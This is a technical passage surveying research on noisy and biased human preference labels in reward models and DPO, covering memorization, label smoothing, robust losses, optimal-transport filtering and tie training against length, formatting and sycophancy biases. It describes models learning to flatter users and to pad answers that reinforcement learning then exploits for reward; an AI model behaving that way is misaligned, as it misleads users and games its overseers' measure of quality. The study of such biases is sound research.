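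Random rating mistakes probably don't explain the sycophancy. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, and with ratings from even a small fraction of them, accidental clicks would largely average out. A thumbs-up for flattery isn't necessarily a mistake either, since the user may have liked the answer. OpenAI's mistake was to give users' approval too much influence over training.

### Inconsistency or difficulty of checking

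Hard questions can make raters less consistent and more likely to reward sycophancy. Suppose raters who can check a claim pick the correct answer 90% of the time. Raters who can't check it either guess or, 90% of the time, pick the answer that agrees with the user.

| Raters who can check | Correct labels if the rest guess | Agreement | Correct labels if the rest favor the user's view | Agreement |
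|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90% | 82% | 90% | 82% |
| 75% | 80% | 68% | 70% | 58% |
| 50% | 70% | 58% | 50% | 50% |
| 25% | 60% | 52% | 30% | 58% |
| 0% | 50% | 50% | 10% | 82% |

If raters who can't check an answer guess, harder questions make the labels noisier but never reward agreement with a false belief. If those raters favor the user's view, the labels reward such agreement once fewer than half of raters can check. As the share who can check falls further, the labels get worse but raters agree with each other more often. An agreement rate of 58% between raters could therefore mean that 70% of the labels are correct or that only 30% are.

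The difficulty of checking answers therefore explains sycophancy better than inconsistency does, provided that raters who can't check lean toward the user's view or the more persuasive answer. This account fits the experiment with misconceptions, where raters did worse on harder claims, and the programming task, where errors were correlated. Neither study varied how easily raters could check while keeping the answers the same. A direct test would give half the raters a reliable source for each claim and compare how often the two halves chose the sycophantic answer.

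Inconsistency could still contribute to sycophancy when data are limited. If a reward model learns agreement with the user more easily than factual accuracy, random label errors could hide the weaker evidence for accuracy first, as they can with length. None of these studies measured sycophancy after flipping labels at random, so this is still a prediction.

The two explanations call for different remedies. Sharma and colleagues suggest both combining more people's votes and helping raters check answers. As with length, voting helps only if most raters choose correctly, whereas a reliable source or more time to read would help even when most raters choose wrongly.

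## Clear labels can teach shortcuts too

A reward model can learn spurious features even from pairs that raters judged clearly and correctly. If the better answer is also the longer one, the model can fit the correct label perfectly by learning length. A developer therefore can't remove every spurious feature by filtering out rater errors.

### What reward models memorize

Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, compared how reward models treat pairs they have trained on with how they treat pairs they have never seen. They used about 58,000 pairs from PRISM and 137,000 from the English part of Community Alignment. From each dataset they drew 25 subsets and trained a reward model on each one. Every rater's pairs appeared in 20 of the subsets and were missing from the other five. A pair's memorization score is

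average P(rater's choice), pair in training − average P(rater's choice), pair not in training,

where P is the probability that the reward model gives to the answer the rater chose. A score near 1 means that the model gets the pair right only if it has trained on it. A score near zero usually means that it would have predicted the choice anyway.

The researchers then computed 84 features of each answer, added information about the raters and chatbots, and trained a small network to predict the reward models' performance from these features. The table shows how much some groups of features contributed, on average, to the predictions for PRISM.

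| Feature group | Pairs in training | Pairs not in training |
|---|---|---|
| Which chatbot wrote the answer | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| Rater's margin | 0.35 | 0.11 |
| Length and complexity | 0.15 | 0.36 |
| Compliance, refusal and similar behavior | 0.12 | 0.25 |
| Sycophancy | 0.02 | 0.04 |

The rater's margin, here the gap between the two ratings, strongly predicted the model's performance on training pairs but not on new ones. Verhoeven and colleagues call this misallocated memorization. They argue that an ideal reward model would handle easy pairs with general rules and memorize only the hard ones.

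This pattern has less interesting possible explanations. For PRISM, the training loss included the rater's margin, a technique from Llama 2 that pushes the model to score two answers further apart when their ratings were further apart. In Community Alignment, raters only picked the best of four answers, so the researchers estimated margins from prompts that several people had seen. If two raters chose different answers to the same prompt, no reward model could predict both choices, so disputed pairs would look poorly memorized anyway. A large margin in PRISM also shows only that one rater felt strongly at the time. Some PRISM raters gave the same answer very different scores on different occasions, so a pair with a large margin isn't necessarily easy.

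The strongest influence in PRISM was which of 21 chatbots had written each answer. The reward models ranked the chatbots much as raters did, with a rank correlation above 0.8. They did much worse on new pairs in which the rater had preferred the less popular chatbot's answer. Favoring the more popular chatbot is a sensible way to guess within PRISM, because better chatbots usually write better answers. But in reinforcement learning all the candidates come from one language model, so knowing which chatbots people like doesn't help to choose between them.

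The models learned a different artifact from Community Alignment, where one chatbot wrote all the answers. They did poorly on new pairs from raters with at most a secondary education, almost all of whom had joined in a second wave of recruitment. The researchers found no difference between these raters and the others in their English or choice of topics.

Length and complexity mattered more than twice as much for new pairs as for training pairs. The reward models easily predicted choices of the longer or more compliant answer but had to memorize choices of a shorter answer or a refusal. In the most heavily memorized PRISM pairs, the chosen answer was brief, sometimes a single word. Sycophancy had little influence overall. The models did worse on new pairs when only the chosen answer accepted the user's framing without question, so they had not generalized a preference for such agreement.

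These results are associations, and the researchers held out each pair only five times. Most of the results come from a model with 1 billion parameters, although a smaller run on PRISM with a 3-billion-parameter model gave similar ones. To study memorization, the researchers trained for three passes over the data, even though accuracy on new pairs was highest after one (65% against 63% for PRISM). Models trained for a single pass probably memorize less.

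### How training accuracy can hide a length rule

Suppose raters chose the longer answer in 620 of 1,000 pairs. A reward model could reach 100% training accuracy by learning that longer is better and memorizing the other 380 pairs as exceptions. On new pairs from the same raters, it would be right 62% of the time, which would not look suspicious beside the 63% on PRISM. But it would be wrong on every new pair in which the rater preferred the shorter answer. The memorization score would be 0 for the 620 pairs that fit the rule and 1 for the 380 exceptions.

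*The Pitfalls of Memorization* (Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2024) shows when a network will rely on a shortcut. In its example, a spurious feature matches the label 90% of the time and is easier to learn than the core feature, which always matches. If examples have no distinguishing details, the network learns the spurious feature first, keeps making mistakes on the exceptions, and eventually learns the core feature to correct them. If each example also has its own random details, the network can use them to memorize the exceptions. The training loss then falls to zero, so further training doesn't teach the network the core feature.

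Bayat and colleagues prove that a linear model with enough of these random details approaches 100% training accuracy while its predictions on new examples follow the spurious feature. All the labels in this example are correct. Text has many distinguishing details, such as names and unusual phrases, so a large reward model trained for several passes over the data could behave the same way.

Mislabeled pairs would also get high memorization scores. Even a reward model that judged quality perfectly would have to memorize every rater mistake, since nothing else in the data predicts it. The lengths of the chosen answers can help distinguish mislabeled pairs from exceptions to a length rule. If raters mistakenly favor longer answers, the chosen answer will be the longer one in most mislabeled pairs. Verhoeven and colleagues found that it was usually the shorter one in memorized pairs, which suggests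 that the model learned a length rule and memorized the exceptions. This isn't conclusive, because if better answers tend to be longer, random mistakes would also produce memorized pairs with short chosen answers.

### Training on the clearest pairs

*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024), an early study of noise in Anthropic's data, provides evidence both for and against cleaning labels. Wang, Zheng and colleagues trained ten reward models on the same pairs in different orders. They defined a pair's preference strength as the chosen answer's score minus the rejected answer's score, averaged over the ten models. About 25% of pairs had a negative strength, which means that the models on average scored the rejected answer higher, even though they had been trained on the opposite label.

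To check this measure, the researchers had GPT-4 label the validation pairs. It agreed with the original label on 95.6% of the 500 pairs with the highest strength, 54.4% of those near zero and 16.4% of the 500 with the lowest. They then divided the training data into ten equal groups by strength and trained a new reward model on each.

| Preference strength | Accuracy of a reward model trained on these pairs alone |
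|---|---|
| Lowest 20% | Worse than guessing |
| Next 20% | About the same as guessing |
| Remaining 60% | Much better than guessing |
| Highest 10% | Good, but not the best |

Flipping the labels of the lowest 20% made those pairs useful for training, which is good evidence that many of the labels were wrong. When the model was trained on the highest 10%, the training loss quickly fell to almost zero while the loss on validation pairs rose. Wang and colleagues conclude that the model was learning surface patterns, though they did not measure length or any other specific pattern.

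In one of their strongest pairs, a user asks for a singer's home address. The chosen answer begins with "No" and calls the request illegal and unethical, while the rejected answer begins with "Yes" and supplies an address. The label is clearly right, but a reward model could learn from it either to protect people's privacy or to prefer answers that begin with "No" over those that begin with "Yes".

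Wrong labels can therefore do harm at the low end of the preference-strength scale, but even correctly labeled pairs at the high end can teach too little. Preference strength measures how confident the models are, and they are most confident when several cues favor the same answer. If a developer keeps only population A's strongest pairs, every label is correct but, as with the gold questions, the better answer is always the longer one. Training can then push the loss toward zero by raising the weight on quality, length or both, because no remaining pair distinguishes between them.

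Wang and colleagues reduced the problem with soft labels, also called label smoothing. For a margin m, the loss becomes

−(1 − α) log σ(m) − α log(1 − σ(m)),

where α is a small number. With α = 0.1, the loss is lowest (0.33) at a margin of 2.20 and rises to 0.60 at a margin of 6, so the model gains nothing by inflating the score for an easy cue. On the strongest 10% of pairs, soft labels kept the training loss away from zero and improved performance on the validation pairs.

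This loss equals the average loss from flipping each label at random with probability α. A controlled amount of random noise can therefore help when the labels are very clear. In the filtered version of population A, smoothing would stop the combined weight at 2.20, but it would not supply the missing evidence needed to determine how much of that weight went to length.

### When flipping labels makes the bias worse

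Flipping the labels that contradict reward models' scores is safe only if the scores are right. In population A, the scores always favor the better answer, so flipping the labels on the 22% of pairs with a negative strength would correct every mistake.

Suppose that careless raters cast 60% of the votes instead of 30%. The fitted reward model scores the longer answer higher in every pair, and 26% of pairs have a negative strength. Flipping the labels on those pairs would make the longer answer win in every pair, even though most of those labels were correct before the flip. The 25% that Wang and colleagues observed fits either case about equally well.

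GPT-4's labels make the second case less likely for their data, but GPT-4 has similar biases. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 Turbo pairs of answers that were identical except for formatting. It preferred the version with bold text 89.5% of the time and the version with a list about 76% of the time. If the reward models and GPT-4 are both biased toward the same surface feature, their agreement is weaker evidence that a human label is wrong.

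Bayat and colleagues treat suspicious examples in the opposite way, giving more weight in training to examples that a model gets wrong when it has not trained on them. On CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, this raised accuracy on the worst-performing group from 47.2% to 90.5%. Extra weight helps when the label is right and the model has learned a shortcut, but if the label is wrong, it helps to flip it instead. A developer would need to have someone carefully check a sample of the disputed pairs before choosing a method.

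### How a model can lean on a feature more than its raters do

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, compared people and reward models on five features: length, list-like structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. To isolate a feature, they had GPT-4o rewrite an answer to add it, then rewrite the result to remove it. They compared these two rewrites so that both answers had been through the same process. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and the majority decided. Three of the researchers judged the vagueness pairs, which often required expert knowledge.

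Four reward models trained on Skywork, a popular preference dataset, scored the wordier version higher 60.1% of the time, while raters preferred it 33.7% of the time. For jargon, the figures were 47.5% and 20.9%. The models also favored vague answers much more often than raters did. But they favored structured answers about as often as raters did, at 89.5%, and sycophantic ones slightly less often.

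Across the five features, having more of the feature had an average correlation of −0.12 with the raters' choices and +0.36 with those of a strong reward model. Part of this gap arises because the researchers recorded only which answer the reward model scored higher, which counts a slight preference the same as a strong one. If two answers are equally good, population A's raters pick the longer one 62% of the time, but the reward model trained on their votes scores it higher every time. The correlations with length would then be 0.24 for the raters and 1 for the model.

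Inconsistency among raters widens the gap by pulling their correlations toward zero. For the length pairs, Bharadwaj and colleagues report 71.9% agreement on a measure that counts a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as two thirds. Three raters choosing by coin toss would average 75%, or a little less if they could also declare ties. The raters' overall dislike of padding is still detectable, but their majority choice on any one pair is not very reliable.

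Neither effect can turn a negative correlation into a positive one. For that, the model must have learned something different from what raters like. Suppose raters value content and slightly dislike length, so that they judge an answer by

content − 0.2 × length.

Suppose raters add 1 point for each unit of content and subtract 0.2 for each unit of length. If each extra unit of length in the training data brings 0.6 units of content on average, a reward model that can measure only length will give length a weight of 0.6 − 0.2 = +0.4, even if the raters never make a mistake. Padding an answer without adding content then raises its reward, even though raters like the answer less.

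A reward model could learn such shortcuts from the Skywork data. In a sample of 2,500 pairs, when only one answer had a list-like structure, it was chosen 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%. Some of those answers were presumably better for other reasons, which the matched rewrites remove. The training labels also came from different people than the ones who judged the rewrites, so some of the gap may reflect a difference between the two groups. Reinforcement learning can then amplify any bias the reward model has, as Shapira and colleagues showed for sycophancy.

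### Retraining on counterfactual pairs

Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to correct the reward models with new training pairs. They took existing pairs in which neither answer had the feature and rewrote the rejected answer to include it. The chosen answer stayed the same, so the original label should still hold. They added 500 to 1,000 of these counterfactual pairs per feature. The table shows the changes in percentage points.

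| Feature | Preference for answers with the feature | Disagreement with raters |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 |
| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 |

The models' average disagreement with raters fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. Only the improvements for vagueness and jargon are clearly larger than chance. The models' preference for wordy answers fell considerably, but their disagreement with raters on those pairs barely changed, perhaps because the raters' own choices were so inconsistent.

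Every new pair penalized the feature, and retraining reduced the preference for all five features, including the two that the models had not overvalued. For structure and sycophancy, disagreement with raters may have increased. Correct labels can introduce a new bias if they always favor or always penalize a feature. A more balanced set would include some pairs in which the answer with the feature is better, such as a recipe written as a numbered list.

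Average scores on RewardBench stayed about the same after retraining, but they cannot show whether the models now rely on something else. When Lamparth and colleagues added a length penalty during reinforcement learning, the chatbot's answers became shorter, as intended. They also became more confident, and less accurate on open-ended factual questions but not on multiple-choice ones. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy did not change. Lamparth and colleagues also reviewed 30 published attempts to reduce biases in preference learning, and none reported enough evidence to rule out that the bias had moved to another feature.

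### A few hundred one-sided pairs

Even a few consistent labels can create a strong preference. Zhang and colleagues started with UltraFeedback pairs in which one answer had a clearly higher rating, and deleted all pairs containing the format they wanted to study. They then added a few pairs in which the two answers differed only in that format and the formatted one won. The table shows how often the resulting reward models preferred the formatted version in 200 test pairs.

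| Added pairs, as a share of the original data | Preference for lists | Preference for bold text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.0% | 57.5% |
| 0.14% | 71.5% | 61.0% |
| 0.35% | 74.0% | 66.0% |
| 0.70% | 77.5% | 88.0% |

The original dataset had at most 71,600 pairs, so 0.7% is no more than about 500. Flipping 500 labels at random would have weakened every feature's association with the labels by only about 1.4%, and it could not have taught the model to favor lists, because the remaining pairs contained none.

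The added pairs have a strong effect for two reasons. The answers in each pair differ only in format, so only the format can explain the label. The pairs also contain all of the dataset's evidence about that format, even though they make up less than 1% of the data. If the dataset had included 5,000 other pairs in which only one answer had a list, and the list had won half of them, 500 more wins would have raised the list's win rate to only 54.5%.

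Length is much harder to shift in this way because answers differ in length in almost every pair. If the longer answer already wins 62% of 71,600 pairs, 500 more wins raise the figure to 62.3%. The experiment is therefore more informative about rare features, such as emojis or a particular opening phrase, than about length. A bias involving a common feature has to recur across many pairs to matter, as Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk expect of a small shift that affects a whole class of prompts.

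Zhang and colleagues then trained chatbots with the biased reward models. DPO made the chatbots use more lists and bold text, and methods that repeatedly generate and score new answers increased the formatting further. After one round with 20,000 prompts, a chatbot trained with such a method was about as biased as one trained using ordinary DPO with 60,000.

Removing every pair with a formatted answer is not a practical way to prevent this. In a separate test, removing every pair with a list or bold text brought the reward model's preferences close to 50%. But it also removed 57% of the training pairs, and the model's accuracy fell in all four RewardBench categories.

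## Robust losses and tie training: which errors each method corrects

A developer can keep suspicious pairs and change the loss instead of deleting or relabeling them. The simplest robust losses assume that every label is wrong with the same probability, which fits random flips but not a bias toward long answers. Later methods estimate how trustworthy each label is. Tie training keeps the loss unchanged and adds new pairs with random labels.

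### Two losses for a single flip rate

Write L(m) for −log σ(m), the usual loss on a pair whose chosen answer leads by a margin m, and ε for the flip rate that the developer assumes. Conservative DPO, which Eric Mitchell proposed in a 2023 note, uses

(1 − ε) L(m) + ε L(−m).

This is label smoothing, the same loss as the soft labels that Wang and Zheng's team used on Anthropic's clearest pairs. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, change the plus sign to a minus and rescale:

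((1 − ε) L(m) − ε L(−m)) / (1 − 2ε).

If the true flip rate is ε, this loss is unbiased, meaning that it averages out to the loss on the correct label. The correct label appears with probability 1 − ε and the wrong one with probability ε, and the unwanted terms from the two cases cancel in the average.

To see what each loss teaches a model, suppose that a share q of the votes on some kind of pair goes to answer A. Averaged over these votes, the conservative loss is lowest when the predicted probability of A is

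(1 − ε)q + ε(1 − q) = ε + (1 − 2ε)q.

The same calculation for the unbiased loss gives

(q − ε) / (1 − 2ε).

The first target uses the worked example's formula for random flips, so conservative DPO can curb overconfidence but can't restore a signal that noise has weakened. The second target inverts that formula, so if flips have reduced a 90% share to 66%, setting ε to 0.3 restores it to 90%.

Chowdhury and colleagues trained GPT-2 to write positive film reviews, using 10,000 pairs labeled by a sentiment classifier, with 40% of the labels flipped at random. After 1,000 steps, the average sentiment score was 0.88 with ordinary DPO, 0.83 with conservative DPO and 0.99 with the unbiased loss, which matched the result of training on clean labels. With a separate reward model and reinforcement learning, however, the conservative loss raised the score from 0.78 to 0.87, and the unbiased loss raised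 it to 0.94.

The unbiased loss is more accurate, but its updates are noisier. In DPO, the size of the update on a pair is 1 − σ(m), which shrinks as the model learns the label. Conservative DPO subtracts ε from this, and the unbiased loss adds ε/(1 − 2ε). At ε = 0.4 the addition is 2, twice the largest update that DPO can make, and it never shrinks. Each wrong label therefore keeps producing large updates in the wrong direction, and only the average over many pairs is right. Chowdhury and colleagues find that their method needs about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many pairs as DPO does with clean labels, the same multiple as in the worked example.

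### Population A under both losses

In population A, the better answer wins 90% of the votes when it is longer and 66% when it is shorter. Smoothing with ε = 0.1 lowers these targets to 82% and 62.8%. The unbiased loss with ε = 0.05 instead raises the original targets to 94.4% and 67.8%.

| Loss | Quality weight | Length weight | Length ÷ quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.43 | 0.77 | 0.54 |
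| Conservative, ε = 0.1 | 1.02 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| Unbiased, ε = 0.05 | 1.79 | 1.04 | 0.58 |

Neither loss removes the length bias, and the unbiased one increases its share. It raises the log-odds of the 90% pairs from 2.20 to 2.83, but those of the 66% pairs only from 0.66 to 0.74. The length weight is half the difference between the log-odds of the two groups, so it grows proportionally faster than the quality weight. Setting ε to 0.1 would be worse, because the target for the 90% pairs would become exactly 1 and their margin would grow without limit.

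The size of the length weight matters as well as its share. With β at 0.1, the odds of the longer of two equally good answers rise by a factor of about 2,100 with the ordinary loss, 140 with smoothing and 34,000 with the unbiased loss. Smoothing raises the odds least, but it also shrinks the quality weight, and a developer could get much the same restraint by raising β.

The unbiased loss corrects random label flips. If 30% of population A's labels are flipped, setting ε to 0.3 returns the weights to 1.43 and 0.77. This also restores the preference for length in the original votes. In population B, the length weight stays at zero under both losses.

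### A flip rate for each pair

Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, replace the single flip rate with an estimate for each pair. Their method, flipping-aware DPO (FA-DPO), uses the loss

−log((1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p)),

where p = σ(m) is the probability that the language model gives to the recorded choice. A small logistic regression predicts ε from the lengths of the two answers, how probable the language model finds them, and the rewards it implicitly gives them. After a warm-up, training alternates between updating this regression and updating the language model.

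The loss multiplies DPO's usual update by

(1 − 2ε)p / ((1 − 2ε)p + ε).

When ε is 0, the factor is 1 and the method is ordinary DPO. When ε is 0.5, the factor is 0 and the pair has no effect on training. Above 0.5, the factor is negative and the model learns the opposite of the recorded label. For example, if ε is 0.8 and the model does not yet favor either response, the update is reversed and has 60% of its normal strength.

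To test this, the researchers built a second logistic model that assigned each pair a flip probability based on its features. They adjusted it until the desired share of pairs had a probability above 0.8, then flipped the labels of all those pairs. FA-DPO's own regression could use only the length features. The table shows how often models based on Pythia-1B ranked clean test pairs from UltraFeedback correctly.

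| Labels flipped | DPO | Conservative DPO | Unbiased loss | FA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 68.2% | 67.2% | 70.1% | 73.1% |
| 20% | 58.6% | 59.0% | 61.7% | 69.8% |
| 40% | 51.9% | 53.9% | 47.7% | 70.8% |

FA-DPO's accuracy barely fell when the share of flipped labels rose from 20% to 40%, and with Llama-3.1-8B it was about 79% at both rates. A fixed rule decided which labels to flip, so a regression that recovers the rule can flip them back. Raters' mistakes are unlikely to follow a rule so exactly. FA-DPO's lead over DPO was smaller in the models' written answers than in accuracy. At 40%, DeepSeek-V3 preferred FA-DPO's answers to the starting model's 69.8% of the time, and DPO's 64.4% of the time.

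At 40%, the unbiased loss did worse than guessing. This may be because it magnified errors that followed a pattern, or because its updates were noisy.

FA-DPO has a more basic limitation in handling length. Its features are the average length of the two answers and the absolute difference between them, so swapping the answers does not change them. The method can learn that raters often err when lengths differ greatly, but not that they err toward the longer answer. If two answers are equally good, p is 0.5 and the formula predicts an even split for any ε, yet population A's raters would choose the longer answer 62% of the time. FA-DPO can fit the excess only by giving the longer answer a higher reward. If the length gap is the same in every pair, FA-DPO estimates a single ε and fits the same target as the unbiased loss.

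Like the torque errors in the robot tasks, the simulated noise depended on a feature without favoring more or less of it. Xu and colleagues plot their estimated flip probabilities against length, but their main results are accuracy and win rates, which cannot show whether the trained models came to favor long answers.

### Leaving doubtful labels unmatched

A mislabeled answer often resembles other answers with the opposite label. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses this resemblance to decide which labels to trust. It matches the recorded labels to the reward model's predictions by optimal transport, which finds the matching with the smallest total difference.

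Their method, SelectiveRM, scores answers one at a time instead of in pairs. The researchers labeled each answer good or bad by splitting ratings at the mean. Each training step then works as follows:

1. A frozen language model turns every prompt and answer into a vector that represents its meaning.
2. The reward model predicts a score for every answer.
3. The cost of matching one answer's label to another's prediction is the squared distance between their vectors plus the loss from comparing that label with that prediction.
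4. An algorithm finds the cheapest matching that covers only a fraction κ of the total.
5. The reward model learns only from what was matched.

If an answer is labeled "bad" but closely resembles answers that the model scores highly, its label is hard to match, and the method tends to leave it out. The method worked best with κ near one minus the error rate, so a developer would have to estimate that rate.

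The researchers flipped training labels in three datasets and tested against the original labels. Compared with ordinary training, SelectiveRM reduced the mean squared error from 0.083 to 0.063 on HelpSteer, from 0.120 to 0.107 on UltraFeedback and from 0.089 to 0.057 on the safety dataset PKU-SafeRLHF. The best earlier method, ILDE, reached 0.066, 0.108 and 0.062. Most of SelectiveRM's gain came from leaving labels out, since a version that did this without comparing meanings reached 0.065, 0.109 and 0.062.

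Pan and colleagues also used the reward models to train chatbots. With Qwen2.5-7B, the safety score on HarmBench, a test with harmful requests, rose from 0.727 to 0.745. Their main results do not measure length or style.

They acknowledge that the method may fail when noise resembles a systematic pattern, as it does when raters share a bias toward length. If many raters call long, padded answers good, their labels agree with one another and are easy for a model to fit. In the version of population A in which careless raters cast 60% of the votes, a model that drops the labels it rates least likely would drop the votes for shorter answers, and about four in five of those votes are correct. RIME, the filter that collapsed in the robot tasks, had a related weakness.

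The same paper estimates that 39% of the labels in Anthropic's data are suspect, against 3.6% in HelpSteer. The 39% figure probably overstates the errors. It covers 321,600 labels, twice the 160,800 training pairs, so the researchers apparently labeled every chosen answer good and every rejected answer bad. A decent answer that lost to an excellent one would then look mislabeled, even though the rater made no mistake.

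### Why more pairs do not remove the bias

Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, ask what DPO learns with unlimited data. For each pair, take the chosen answer's value of a feature minus the rejected answer's value. Let μ_c be the average difference for a core feature, μ_s the average for a spurious one, and C the average product of the two differences. If both features are scaled so that their average squared difference is 1 and margins are small, the spurious feature's contribution to the margin has the weight

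2(μ_s − Cμ_c) / (1 − C²).

Mean bias is the part of the weight that comes from μ_s, and leakage is the part that comes from C. In population A, length and quality are independent, so C is zero and the whole length weight is mean bias. The formula gives 2 × 0.24 = 0.48, but the exact weight is 0.77 because population A's margins are too large for the approximation to be accurate.

Every quantity in the formula is an average over the distribution the data come from, so collecting more pairs from that distribution does not remove the spurious weight. Random flips multiply μ_c and μ_s by 1 − 2e and do not change C, so they shrink every weight by the same factor, as in the worked example.

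Moya and colleagues prove that either mean bias or correlation is generally enough to give a spurious feature some weight. One exception matters for rater error. Suppose the better answer is the longer one in 75% of pairs, so that C is 0.5, and population B's raters judge only quality. They choose the longer answer 65% of the time, which gives μ_s = 0.305 and μ_c = 0.61. Because μ_s equals C × μ_c, the two terms cancel and length gets no weight. Correlation between length and quality is therefore harmless if raters judge only quality and the model can measure it fully, but it becomes a problem when the model can measure length and misses part of the quality.

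The formula also shows why it isn't enough to check that chosen and rejected answers have the same average length. If better answers tend to be longer and the averages are equal, then μ_s is zero, C is positive and the weight on length is negative, so the model learns to penalize length.

A spurious weight causes harm when its feature stops correlating with quality. If long answers are better as often in use as in training, a model that favors length may still choose well. Reinforcement learning tends to break the correlation because it searches for high-reward answers and can lengthen them without improving them.

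### Ties with random labels

To reduce the spurious weight, Moya and colleagues add ties, which are pairs of equally good answers that differ only in spurious features. They label one answer in each tie "chosen" at random, with equal probability, and train the model on the ties and the original preference data with the ordinary DPO loss.

In a tie between a concise answer and a padded version of it, the model minimizes its loss by scoring the two equally. The loss averaged over the two possible labels is 0.69 at a margin of zero and 1.13 at a margin of 2. Training on ties therefore penalizes any weight on length, but not weight on quality, which is the same in both answers.

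Ties leave the formula's sum of length differences unchanged on average, because positive and negative differences cancel, but they increase the sum of squared differences. The table shows the exact weights when a developer adds ties to population A's votes.

| Ties per ordinary pair | Quality weight | Length weight | Length ÷ quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.43 | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| 1 | 1.29 | 0.29 | 0.22 |
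| 3 | 1.27 | 0.13 | 0.10 |

Labeling ties by coin flip, where the two answers differ only in length, removes mainly the length bias, whereas a 50% flip rate on the original pairs would erase the quality signal as well. The tie labels need to be random because population A's raters would choose the padded answer 62% of the time, and the model would learn the bias again from their labels.

In the largest test, a small language model recommended one of two hotels. Price, distance and rating determined which hotel was better. Irrelevant details such as building age and lobby size correlated with quality in the training data, and the researchers then changed that correlation.

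| Irrelevant details and quality in the test | DPO | DPO with ties |
|---|---|---|
| Related as in training | 92.3% | 92.4% |
| Unrelated | 74.0% | 82.9% |
| Related in the opposite way | 64.2% | 86.7% |

Training with ties improved accuracy by more than 22 points in the hardest case without lowering it in the easiest. However, the model trained with ties did better on the reversed test than on the unrelated one. If it still relied on the old relationship, it would have done worse on the reversed test, so the tests may differ in some other way.

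The experiment is also an easier test of the method than real preference data would be. A hotel's lobby size is a separate field that anyone can change without changing the price, whereas it is harder to pad an answer without changing its clarity. The researchers describe building ties at scale as an open problem.

Pairs that raters happen to call ties are a poor substitute for pairs matched on core features. One answer might have the correct date but omit a step, while the other lists every step but gets the date wrong. The answers are about equally good, but labeling them at random would teach the model to ignore dates and steps, which are core features. In *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that adding tied translation and summarization pairs to ordinary DPO training made performance worse. DPO variants that treat a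 tie as a third possible outcome avoided this decline.

Tie training also depends on someone judging that the two answers are equally good. A commenter on the forum post *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better* points out that developers never observe whether an answer is good, only whether it looks good to someone who has made a certain effort, and the reply accepts this. Ties that careful raters have checked can reduce the weight on features that impress hasty raters, but they can't correct a mistake that the careful raters share. Tie training therefore suits length bias, where more time and attention would help. It helps less with a widespread misconception, because raters who believe it could call a true answer and a false one equally good.

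### Which ties to add

*Selective Tie Learning* (October 2026) observes that a model learns more from some ties than from others. The researchers create a candidate tie by matching the winning answer from an ordinary pair with a copy whose spurious features have been changed. They then compute the margin m by which an already trained model scores the original above the altered version. The tie's effect on the weights is proportional to tanh(m/2), so a tie that the model already scores as equal has no effect.

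The best choice also depends on how the other weights readjust, and calculating this requires the second derivatives of the loss and some knowledge of the spurious features. Training on some ties even increases reliance on spurious features. A simpler rule is to pick the ties with the largest margins in either direction. Among rules that use only the margins, this one is provably the best on average if the differences between the answers follow a particular bell-shaped distribution.

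Tests of the rule used a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on a hotel task and a safety task. In the safety task, the safer answer always won, and it usually had more emojis in the training data but fewer in the test data. With 500 ties, the largest-margin rule reached 92.1% accuracy on reversed hotel pairs, compared with 74.6% for ties picked at random. On the safety task, the figures were 68.4% and 59.3%. In both tasks, 500 ties chosen by the rule gave higher accuracy than 750 random ones.

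On natural text, the rule could select the wrong ties. If shortening an answer accidentally removes a useful warning, the model may score the original much higher. The rule would select this pair even though the large margin reflects a difference in quality, and training would teach the model that the warning doesn't matter. A developer would want people to check the selected ties before training, and checking 500 is at least feasible.

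The closest earlier method is RRM (2025), which also adds neutral comparisons when training reward models. According to *Selective Tie Learning*, RRM keeps many of these comparisons even after filtering, so training takes more compute.

### Canceling the average difference

Training on ties penalizes a model for using a spurious feature. *Style-Debiased DPO* instead cancels the average difference between chosen and rejected answers that teaches the model the feature. It does so in an unusual setting, where the chosen answer is a reference answer and the rejected one is the model's own attempt. In about two thirds of the pairs, the model's attempt was factually correct and differed from the reference only in style, so ordinary DPO suppressed correct knowledge along with the style.

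The method uses another language model to find pairs with no real factual difference and reverses their labels. If p is the share of pairs with a real factual difference, each reversed pair gets the weight p / (1 − p). When p is one third, the weight is one half, so the reversed two thirds balance the remaining third and the effect of style cancels. The cancellation is exact only at the start of training and assumes that the style difference is the same in every pair. In the experiments, the reversed version of DPO improved accuracy on questions about long stories, and ordinary DPO did not.

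In the worked example, suppose a developer adds 24 pairs of equally good answers for every 100 of population A's votes and always labels the shorter answer as chosen, instead of tossing a coin. The average length difference between chosen and rejected answers is then zero, and the fitted weights are 1.27 for quality and exactly zero for length. This is better than the result 300 coin-toss ties would give. But the developer can choose the right number of pairs only because the size of the bias is known. With 50 pairs, the model would learn to penalize length. One-sided counterfactual pairs had a similar effect on reward models, lowering their preference for structured answers that they had not overvalued. Coin-toss ties can't overshoot in this way, and they don't require an estimate of the raters' average bias. The proof behind BA-DPO shows that this bias can't be estimated from the votes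 alone.

### When the bias moves to another feature

Long answers often have other traits, such as more caveats, so a method that suppresses only length may lead the model to rely on one of those traits instead. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution.

Their main evidence is the length-penalty experiment mentioned earlier. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with reinforcement learning and subtracted up to 8 points of reward for every 100 tokens. The table compares the results with no penalty and with the strongest penalty, each averaged over four runs.

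| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
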